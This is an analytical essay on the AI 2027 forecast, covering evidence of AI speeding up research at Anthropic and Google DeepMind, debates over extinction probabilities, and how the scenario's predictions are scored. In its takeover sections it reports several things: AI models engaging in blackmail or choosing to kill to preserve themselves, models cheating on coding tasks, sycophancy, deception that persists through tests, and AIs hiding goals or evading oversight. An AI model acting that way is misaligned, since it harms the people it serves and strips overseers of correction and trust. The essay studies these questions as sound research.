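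Kokotajlo and Lifland's eight friends estimated that the best researcher's taste is only 3.25 times better than the median researcher's, and 3.25² is about 10. The two estimates in favour of a fast take-off, 100 and 10, differ by a factor of ten because squaring a guess also squares its error. Both assume that taste keeps improving beyond the human range as it does within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the best living researchers are close to the limit. They are probably right, but the next step up could still be worth 100, 10 or 2.

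The survey about using a tenth of the computing power doesn't show whether there is a ceiling on the speed of progress either. If the pattern in the answers continued indefinitely, researchers who thought 250 times as fast on the same chips would make progress about 28 times as fast, and there would be no ceiling. But there is a ceiling if some discoveries require a certain number of large experiments. Nobody can tell which is true from guesses about a tenfold cut in computing power, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were unwilling to extend the answers to a hundredfold cut.

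### What METR found at Anthropic

Data for checking the take-off step became available in 2026. METR, the evaluator that produced the time-horizon data, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, but this conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

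The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to the passages Zvi quotes, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Without the newest unreleased models, the figure was about 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Anthropic's Claude models became able to write code on their own for hours. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

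Individual staff report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with another model a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If staff really were 12 times as productive and progress only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would mean that about 45% of whatever sets the pace hadn't sped up at all. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

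Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided each line was as useful and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation. Even if researchers produced twice as much, the company would not necessarily advance twice as fast, because progress also depends on chips.

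Critics have questioned the size and cause of the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that, he estimated from the scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the only part of the analysis Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with its rivals, so it could have been partly catching up. METR itself warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

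Progress can also speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That is a reasonable motive, but without the evidence readers have to rely on the judgement of METR's staff, who disagreed among themselves.

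### The 1.7-fold pace

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's two figures to estimate that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If overall progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, addition gives 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. But speed-ups multiply, so it makes more sense to take 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. With the index's figure of 1.9 instead of 2, both methods give about 1.7.

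The result depends on uncertain inputs. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Ord's figure of 1.4 for the overall acceleration would put AI's contribution at 1.3. If AI were responsible for half of a doubling instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7-fold pace five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the scenario reaches it in about the spring of 2027. The 1.7 covers all AI progress, while the scenario's multipliers, 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, cover only algorithmic progress. AI doesn't yet speed up the supply of chips, so algorithms must advance more than 1.7 times as fast to produce that overall pace. If algorithms supply a quarter of all progress, they must advance 3.8 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for March 2027.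 If they supply half, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in the take-off supplement, 2.4 times is enough. The scenario reaches that figure earlier, so Anthropic's lead is shorter. The claim that Anthropic was ahead of the scenario is more believable than the exact number of months.

The speed-up surprised even the forecasters. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's new model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

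### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of changes without human work in September, up from 7.5% in April. Argon solved only about half the problems in an internal test, and people still chose the research directions and designed the experiments.

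Google DeepMind also tracks an index built from 92 tests, which had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, the same as the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance, but a real acceleration of that size could easily go undetected in a few months of data. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The report's overall judgement also drew on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists.

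At the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that using AI to help build new models was driving the recent leap in Google's models. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports no figures to support this. Google's own report had found little effect in October, but the company had released more models since then, so both statements could have been true when they were made. Still, an executive's praise for new products is weaker evidence than an index with a baseline, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made similar remarks in the same month as the report.

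Anthropic could be using AI more effectively in research than Google DeepMind, or it could have started further behind. Google DeepMind's figures are a good reason not to assume that METR's result holds for the whole industry.

### From twofold to 250-fold

METR's result is evidence against the view that AI could never noticeably speed up a whole company's progress. It also makes the first speed-up in the take-off model look reasonable. If algorithms are already advancing 2.4 to 3.8 times as fast at Anthropic, a figure of 5 for a superhuman coder is not a large increase.

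It is much weaker evidence for the later speed-ups, because a bottleneck that will eventually matter a lot can be almost invisible now. Suppose again that 5% of the work can't go faster. To make the work as a whole go 1.7 times as fast, AI has to do the other 95% 1.77 times as fast. With no bottleneck, it would have to do everything 1.7 times as fast, and no survey or benchmark could detect the difference. The difference grows at higher speeds. To make the whole go 10 times as fast, AI has to do the other 95% 19 times as fast, and it can never make the whole go 25 times as fast, however fast it does that 95%.

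METR looked for bottlenecks, including limits on computing power for experiments, and saw no sign of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is the evidence most relevant to the disagreement between Newman and Greenblatt. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and METR isn't confident in the conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it learned more.

The kind of help matters too. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though it may soon do more by itself. A 25-fold speed-up requires AIs that choose experiments as well as run them, and a 250-fold speed-up requires AIs that choose them far better than any person can. An assistant's ability to write code quickly is weak evidence about whether AIs can do either. With a 5-fold speed-up, the human-only estimates still imply 24 years to superintelligence on fixed hardware.

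Better evidence could come from comparing researchers' productivity with the company's overall pace of progress as the models improve. If AI takes over more of the research and progress stays at about twice the old rate, something else is holding it back. If progress reaches five or ten times the old rate without a matching increase in chips, Newman's bottleneck argument will be much harder to defend.

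## What could count as evidence for takeover and extinction

The race ending of *AI 2027* requires more than a fast take-off. The AIs must also have goals their makers didn't intend, hide those goals, become able to overpower everyone else, and decide to kill. No AI has done all of this, nobody could repeat it as an experiment, and there is no accepted theory for calculating how it would go.

### The case against giving a number

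The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or a good record of judgement.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and defining "similar" differently might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either because,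 as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few for a good trendline, and any trend would describe today's AI instead of the future AI that people fear.

Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has seen one. They use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger, and physics to calculate what size would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and there are no equations for those that are nearly as reliable.

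The remaining evidence is judgement, and experts' personal estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Knowing who has predicted elections well helps little in choosing between these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a good overall record and still be hugely wrong about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

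That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because roughly 5 of the events would happen and the second forecaster would have predicted 10. So people can detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks if they have enough similar questions. The main problem is still that nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble extinction by AI.

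Averaging many experts' estimates may not help, because the experts may share a bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and accept forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on estimates that nobody can justify.

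### Acting without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is not wrong in principle. The harder problem for their position is that governments have to act one way or another. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.1% as much as the catastrophe would. A simple cost-benefit comparison favors the policy if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the policy on cost-benefit grounds is implicitly judging that the risk is lower than that, even if no official states a figure.

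Narayanan and Kapoor also make an uncertain prediction when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but not evidence that the risk is low.

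Stating a number also prevents misunderstandings, because a word like "optimist" can hide a disagreement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

A single number can still hide how little someone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, depending on the three unseen sides. Someone who had to guess the probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

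Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts on AI risk to give three figures that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it counts against one, and how much is ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case the 25% comes from almost no evidence. The three figures describe the expert's view more honestly than a single percentage does, but an official who sees 0.996 assigned to ignorance still has to decide what to do.

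Defenders also argue that people can test parts of the story separately, even if they can't test the whole.

### A story whose authors vouch only for the ending

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different extinction story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its three parts follows Sable, a fictional AI that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Its makers give it a large set of mathematics problems. The story eventually leads to a global pandemic in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version.

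Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". They accept that any one detailed path is very unlikely, and are confident only about where the paths lead. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their one "easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

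This protects them from Marcus's kind of criticism, but they then need good reasons to think that nearly all paths end the same way. People can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster because they have seen many such games. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several bad options at some points in the story, but they chose the options themselves.

Critics distrust the numbers because there are no repeated trials, but people who expect disaster give this as one of their main reasons. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, doubt that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and are answering people who say their work endangers the world. They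 point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix faults. How much that helps depends on the speed of the take-off. In *AI 2027*, the middle stage lasts only months, and the AI hides some of its faults.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give AIs the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before the first superhuman AI.

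### Does training produce the wrong goals?

AIs have often done things their makers didn't want. Barnett and colleagues list the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaging in blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and an update making OpenAI's ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one should expect if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and distinctly human. That is a fair objection to calling the drives "alien", but it isn't very reassuring about *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in that scenario come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. One of those things is power, which many humans also want.

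The examples don't show whether a much more capable AI would have lasting goals or only bad habits. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, which produced humans who love ice cream, though nobody could have predicted that from the pressure to survive and reproduce. Barnett and colleagues answer that training is more like bringing up a child, because it adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network, whereas evolution can change only genes. Someone raised where everyone thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will probably think so too. The comparison with child-rearing seems closer to how training works, but the dispute is about an AI with power over everyone else, and nobody knows how people raised that way would behave in that position.

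Lifland acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had little basis for predicting whether alignment would succeed. He said they made the AI misaligned probably because that was the team's median view at the start, and that he is "generally confused" about the chance that alignment succeeds. They had no model of alignment comparable to their take-off model. He has since tried a very simple one, in which success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. But he thinks it lacks the most important part, a way to work out which goals a given kind of training is likely to produce.

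### Could an AI hide them?

Lohn cites evidence that, under test conditions, AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. As Lohn says, experts can't tell from this when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize extinction forecasts, but they accept some of this part of the argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. That November, they and several *AI 2027* authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Both sides expect AIs to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, and advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

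If an AI can hide its goals, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of having a dangerous goal, and a safe AI passes a certain test 98% of the time.

| How often a dangerous AI passes | Chance that it is dangerous after a pass | Chance that it is dangerous after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 90% | 19% | 56% |

If dangerous AIs are good at hiding, passing the test lowers the 20% by only about one percentage point.

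Barnett and colleagues call this kind of reasoning unfalsifiable. They say that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They are right that friendly behaviour is evidence, because anyone who treats a failed test as evidence of danger must treat a pass as at least slight evidence of safety. However, people know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AIs, and tests are a poor way to get it because they miss the AIs that successfully hide their goals.

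### Could it overpower everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found it possible but extremely difficult, and that they found pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. In *AI 2027*, the AIs wait more than two years. Lifland told AXRP that they are effectively in control by the end of 2027, but want factories and power plants that can run without people before they take any risk.

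The need for physical experiments could also slow an AI down. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent chooses good ideas more often, but each test takes just as long. Let *β* be the chance that an agent goes straight to the best idea instead of choosing at random, and *r* the share of ideas that are any good. The more intelligent agent then finds good ideas faster by a factor of:

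(β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r)

If *β* is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, the advantage cannot exceed 9. When tests took 100 times as long, as they might outside a computer, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. In purely digital work, requiring agents to get permission for some steps cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8.

The limit of 9 follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as choosing well from a list. A superintelligence might think of ideas that aren't on the list, or find quicker tests. Luuk is also arguing against catastrophes that take between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, so the argument may not rule out the much slower takeover in *AI 2027*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that self-improving AI will make all calculations about what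 AI can't do "moot". That answer would dismiss any proposed limit, so it is only as good as the project's evidence for the take-off.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the most detailed objection to this part of the story in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He sets aside the arguments about timelines and alignment and objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that people with that technology should be able to protect themselves from the biological weapons that kill everyone in 2030.

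He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold, though he allows for anything from 10 to 20. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to 1 or less, so outbreaks would die out, but a tenfold reduction would not be enough. The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not attack at all if it was likely to fail even partially.

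Buterin admits that this works only if the AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack them all and can't persuade people to stop defending themselves. He expects AI to find nearly all the bugs in critical software before the software is used, and wants people to have their own loyal AIs to help them resist manipulation. If millions of copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't produce secure code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

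Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that nobody in the race ending has a loyal AI, because nobody has worked out how to make one. He imagined OpenBrain and its Chinese counterpart absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028. The AIs that cure cancer would then also design the defences, and could leave out any that would stop them. He agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack, but feared that a rival six months behind would lose.

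Tom Davidson, the take-off researcher, was less worried about six months, because building things in the physical world takes years. He also suggested that the company could catch an AI that was holding back by asking it and a group of human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and being suspicious if the AI missed a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a few suspicious employees could persuade leaders who trusted the AI.

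Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier, perhaps more like a war, and that people would have more time to build defences if superintelligence came later. He asked Buterin to write a rival scenario and predicted that it would be hard to explain who builds the loyal AIs in time.

His reply is consistent, but it depends on mergers that don't appear in the published race ending, so Buterin found a real gap. It also depends on a few companies being far ahead. Lifland told AXRP that the team assumed a single leader because OpenAI was probably ahead in early 2024, and that they now expect a closer race. More companies would give the defenders in Buterin's argument more AIs to work with, if at least one was trustworthy. If none were, the AIs might cooperate with each other against people. The argument about biological weapons therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can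 give a powerful AI the right goals.

### Would it kill everyone?

Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told AXRP that he puts the chance of this step, a misaligned AI killing all humans, below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. In the invented example earlier, an AI took power in 9.2% of futures. If it killed everyone in half of those futures, the chance of extinction would be 4.6%.

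Lifland's main reason for doubt is that keeping people alive would only slightly slow a superintelligence's construction projects, so an AI that cared about humans even a little might do it. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He adds that moderate disagreement about this probably shouldn't change what people do. That makes sense for anyone trying to prevent a takeover, but the disagreement matters for judging a scenario in which almost everyone dies.

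In a hypothetical situation that Anthropic constructed, several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those crises were between two rival powers, as in the years around 1960, and Lohn notes that the simulations don't show how far real leaders would defer to an AI. Neither result is much evidence of how an AI would act after taking over, when it would have no enemy to defeat and humans would not threaten its survival.

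### What could change people's minds

More examples of bad behaviour may not settle the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about what causes what, and rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that useful experiments would test the causal claims directly.

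For three of the four steps, researchers could look for such evidence before any AI is able to take over.

| Claim | Should worry a sceptic | Should reassure a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces lasting goals that nobody intended | The same unwanted goal appears in unrelated situations and survives attempts to remove it | Developers correctly predict how one new model after another will behave in unfamiliar situations |
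| AIs can hide these goals | A model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching | Testers find nearly every goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model, even a very capable one |
| The leading AI could overpower everyone else | In exercises, it beats defenders whose AIs are a few months behind | The defenders keep winning as the AIs improve |

These results would come from AIs that can't yet take over. How far they apply to an AI that can is a matter of judgement, and Yudkowsky and Soares would apply them much less than Barnett and colleagues would.

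In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if, within a decade, companies build and deploy AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, which is a step in that direction. But this is evidence about how fast AI is improving, not about what a superintelligence would want.

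There is no comparable test for whether an AI would kill people it no longer needed. A forecaster can only reason about what it might value and what it would give up by sparing them. Anyone who gives a probability of extinction should therefore give the probability of a takeover separately, so that readers can use their own estimate of how likely a takeover is to lead to extinction.

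## Stress-testing a scenario and scoring it against events

The main defence of writing a detailed scenario is that it makes many smaller claims people can dispute or check, even though nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would behave. Lifland told AXRP that a detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one but gives readers something to disagree with. They can name the event they find implausible and build a different story from there. One critic in *Comments on AI 2027* saw no reason to publish a precise story that its authors didn't believe. Another commenter replied that a precise story contains mechanisms people can reuse to think about other futures.

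A scenario should also become more useful as the dates in it arrive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe writing down a concrete path, later checking whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then moving the rest of the forecast earlier or later. Someone who publishes only a median date has nothing to check until that date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar point. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but favors a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that would come due sooner.

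All this works only if critics accept the invitation and somebody grades the results fairly.

### Bets

Kokotajlo and colleagues asked sceptics to propose bets, and about three weeks after the launch they had confirmed two. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge it. The terms were favourable under Kokotajlo's median forecast of early 2028, but not under Lifland's of 2030.

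The result of the bet will be limited evidence about who is right. Suppose a believer gives the event a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the result favours the believer's view by 6 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic's by only 2.25 to 1 (90% to 40%). A loss would therefore be fairly mild evidence against the authors' view, and a $100 stake doesn't show that either side was very confident.

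The other bet covers the whole scenario. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* will have turned out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the team would break even on average with a one in nine (11%) chance of winning. Three weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the team member who announced the bet complained that at these odds they were practically giving Kulveit money. This suggests surprisingly little confidence in their new forecast, even allowing for how good the 2021 scenario was.

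Kulveit's bet has the advantage of outside judges. They will come from a group that includes Tetlock, the psychologist who studied expert forecasts, and the three best AIs available at the time. But the published terms contain no scoring rule, so the judges will have to decide how many correct details make up for superintelligence not arriving.

Most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't want to bet on the same question repeatedly, so they asked for conditional bets about what would follow the explosion if it happened. Such bets would test the later chapters well, but nobody can collect on them unless the explosion happens.

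### Rival scenarios and awkward questions

The team also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed with the entries, and told AXRP he would have liked more work building on the scenario, given how much attention it got. The weak response isn't very surprising, since *AI 2027* took a small team more than a year.

Yitz wrote a rival story about a chain of economic and political shocks, but accepted most of the scenario's technical assumptions. titotal, the physicist who audited the timelines model, challenged them in "Slopworld 2035", a story about the dangers of mediocre AI. The story is a useful reminder that AI might do a lot of harm without becoming superhuman. It is too early to give a story set in 2035 a final grade, but its premise already looks weaker after a year in which progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed.

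Some of the best challenges were questions about the existing story. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back in the slowdown ending when OpenBrain cuts the shared memory of Agent-4's copies. Agent-4 knows how the company might detect its disloyalty and can read network traffic as part of its security work, so it should see this coming.

Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had considered while writing. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at company politics, or the committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. If Agent-4 were persuasive enough to prevent the decision, the result would look like the race ending. The objection therefore makes the hopeful ending less believable but doesn't affect the race ending. The authors wanted a concrete story to prompt questions like this, which nobody could have asked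 about a general statement that AI might be hard to control.

The audit by titotal changed the forecast more than any other challenge did, and the forecasters accepted several of its points in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Lifland still rejects nearly everything titotal wrote against the value of this kind of forecasting. He told AXRP that whether a model has errors and whether modelling is useful are separate questions. He is right, but a method that relies on outsiders to find errors only works if they have time to look. Outsiders scrutinized the timelines supplement, but they have given the later chapters much less attention.

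### A charge of misused sources

One critic claimed that the scenario repeatedly misrepresents the papers it cites. The example is iterated distillation and amplification, which trains Agent-3 to do quickly what used to take a lot of computation. The scenario mentions earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence and links to a 2018 paper, *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*.

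That paper reports experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 connections. It explicitly leaves real-world tasks to future work. The critic is right that results on five toy problems are not even a minor success in general intelligence.

The wider accusation is weaker. One bad citation doesn't establish a pattern, and the scenario's next claim, that the technique had worked for years on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers, is much closer to the paper's results. The extension to tasks without clear answers is a prediction about 2027, which no paper from 2018 could confirm. A reader who followed the link would learn that the idea existed and that the evidence for it was thin. The charge is still a useful warning about the format, because a link beside a sentence looks like support for it, and in a story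 about the future many links can only show where an idea came from.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened and estimated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved at the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 72% when the scenario came out. The authors expected it to rise 13 points, to 85%, by mid-2025. The best score they found for that time was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points. Dividing 2.5 by 13 gives a multiplier of about 0.19.

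Other people could reasonably get a different answer. Some companies also publish a higher score, for which the model makes many attempts in parallel and a program picks the best. Commenters on an earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), disagreed about whether that score counts. One also noted that the top score on the benchmark's own website in April 2025 was only 65.4%.

| Scores used | April 2025 | August 2025 | Multiplier |
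|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo's | 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Starting from the benchmark's website | 65.4% | 74.5% | 0.46 |
| With many parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80% | 0.66 |

A short forecast exaggerates such differences, because a few points at the start or end make up a large share of the expected rise.

The other results were mixed. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had a leading company worth that much in June. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, though probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The length of coding tasks that AIs could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the published graph.

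Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaging within each category of prediction and then across the categories. Giving each prediction equal weight produced higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. They preferred the lower figure because their main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. That is a good reason, and they deserve credit for leading with the less flattering number.

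At 65% of the scenario's pace, the take-off that fills 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which is late 2027. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In July 2026 they added a note that a preliminary look at newer data gave about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this.

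The two gradings used different lists of predictions. In August, the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which included one of the worst misses, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly come true. Retiring old predictions is reasonable, but it makes the rise from 65% harder to interpret. An outsider could avoid this problem by scoring the full list each time.

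The August team's largest error was on public attention, which showed no change in the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, and they may well be right. But a forecaster who questions a measure only after it gives a bad result is grading leniently, and should question the measures that gave good results just as hard.

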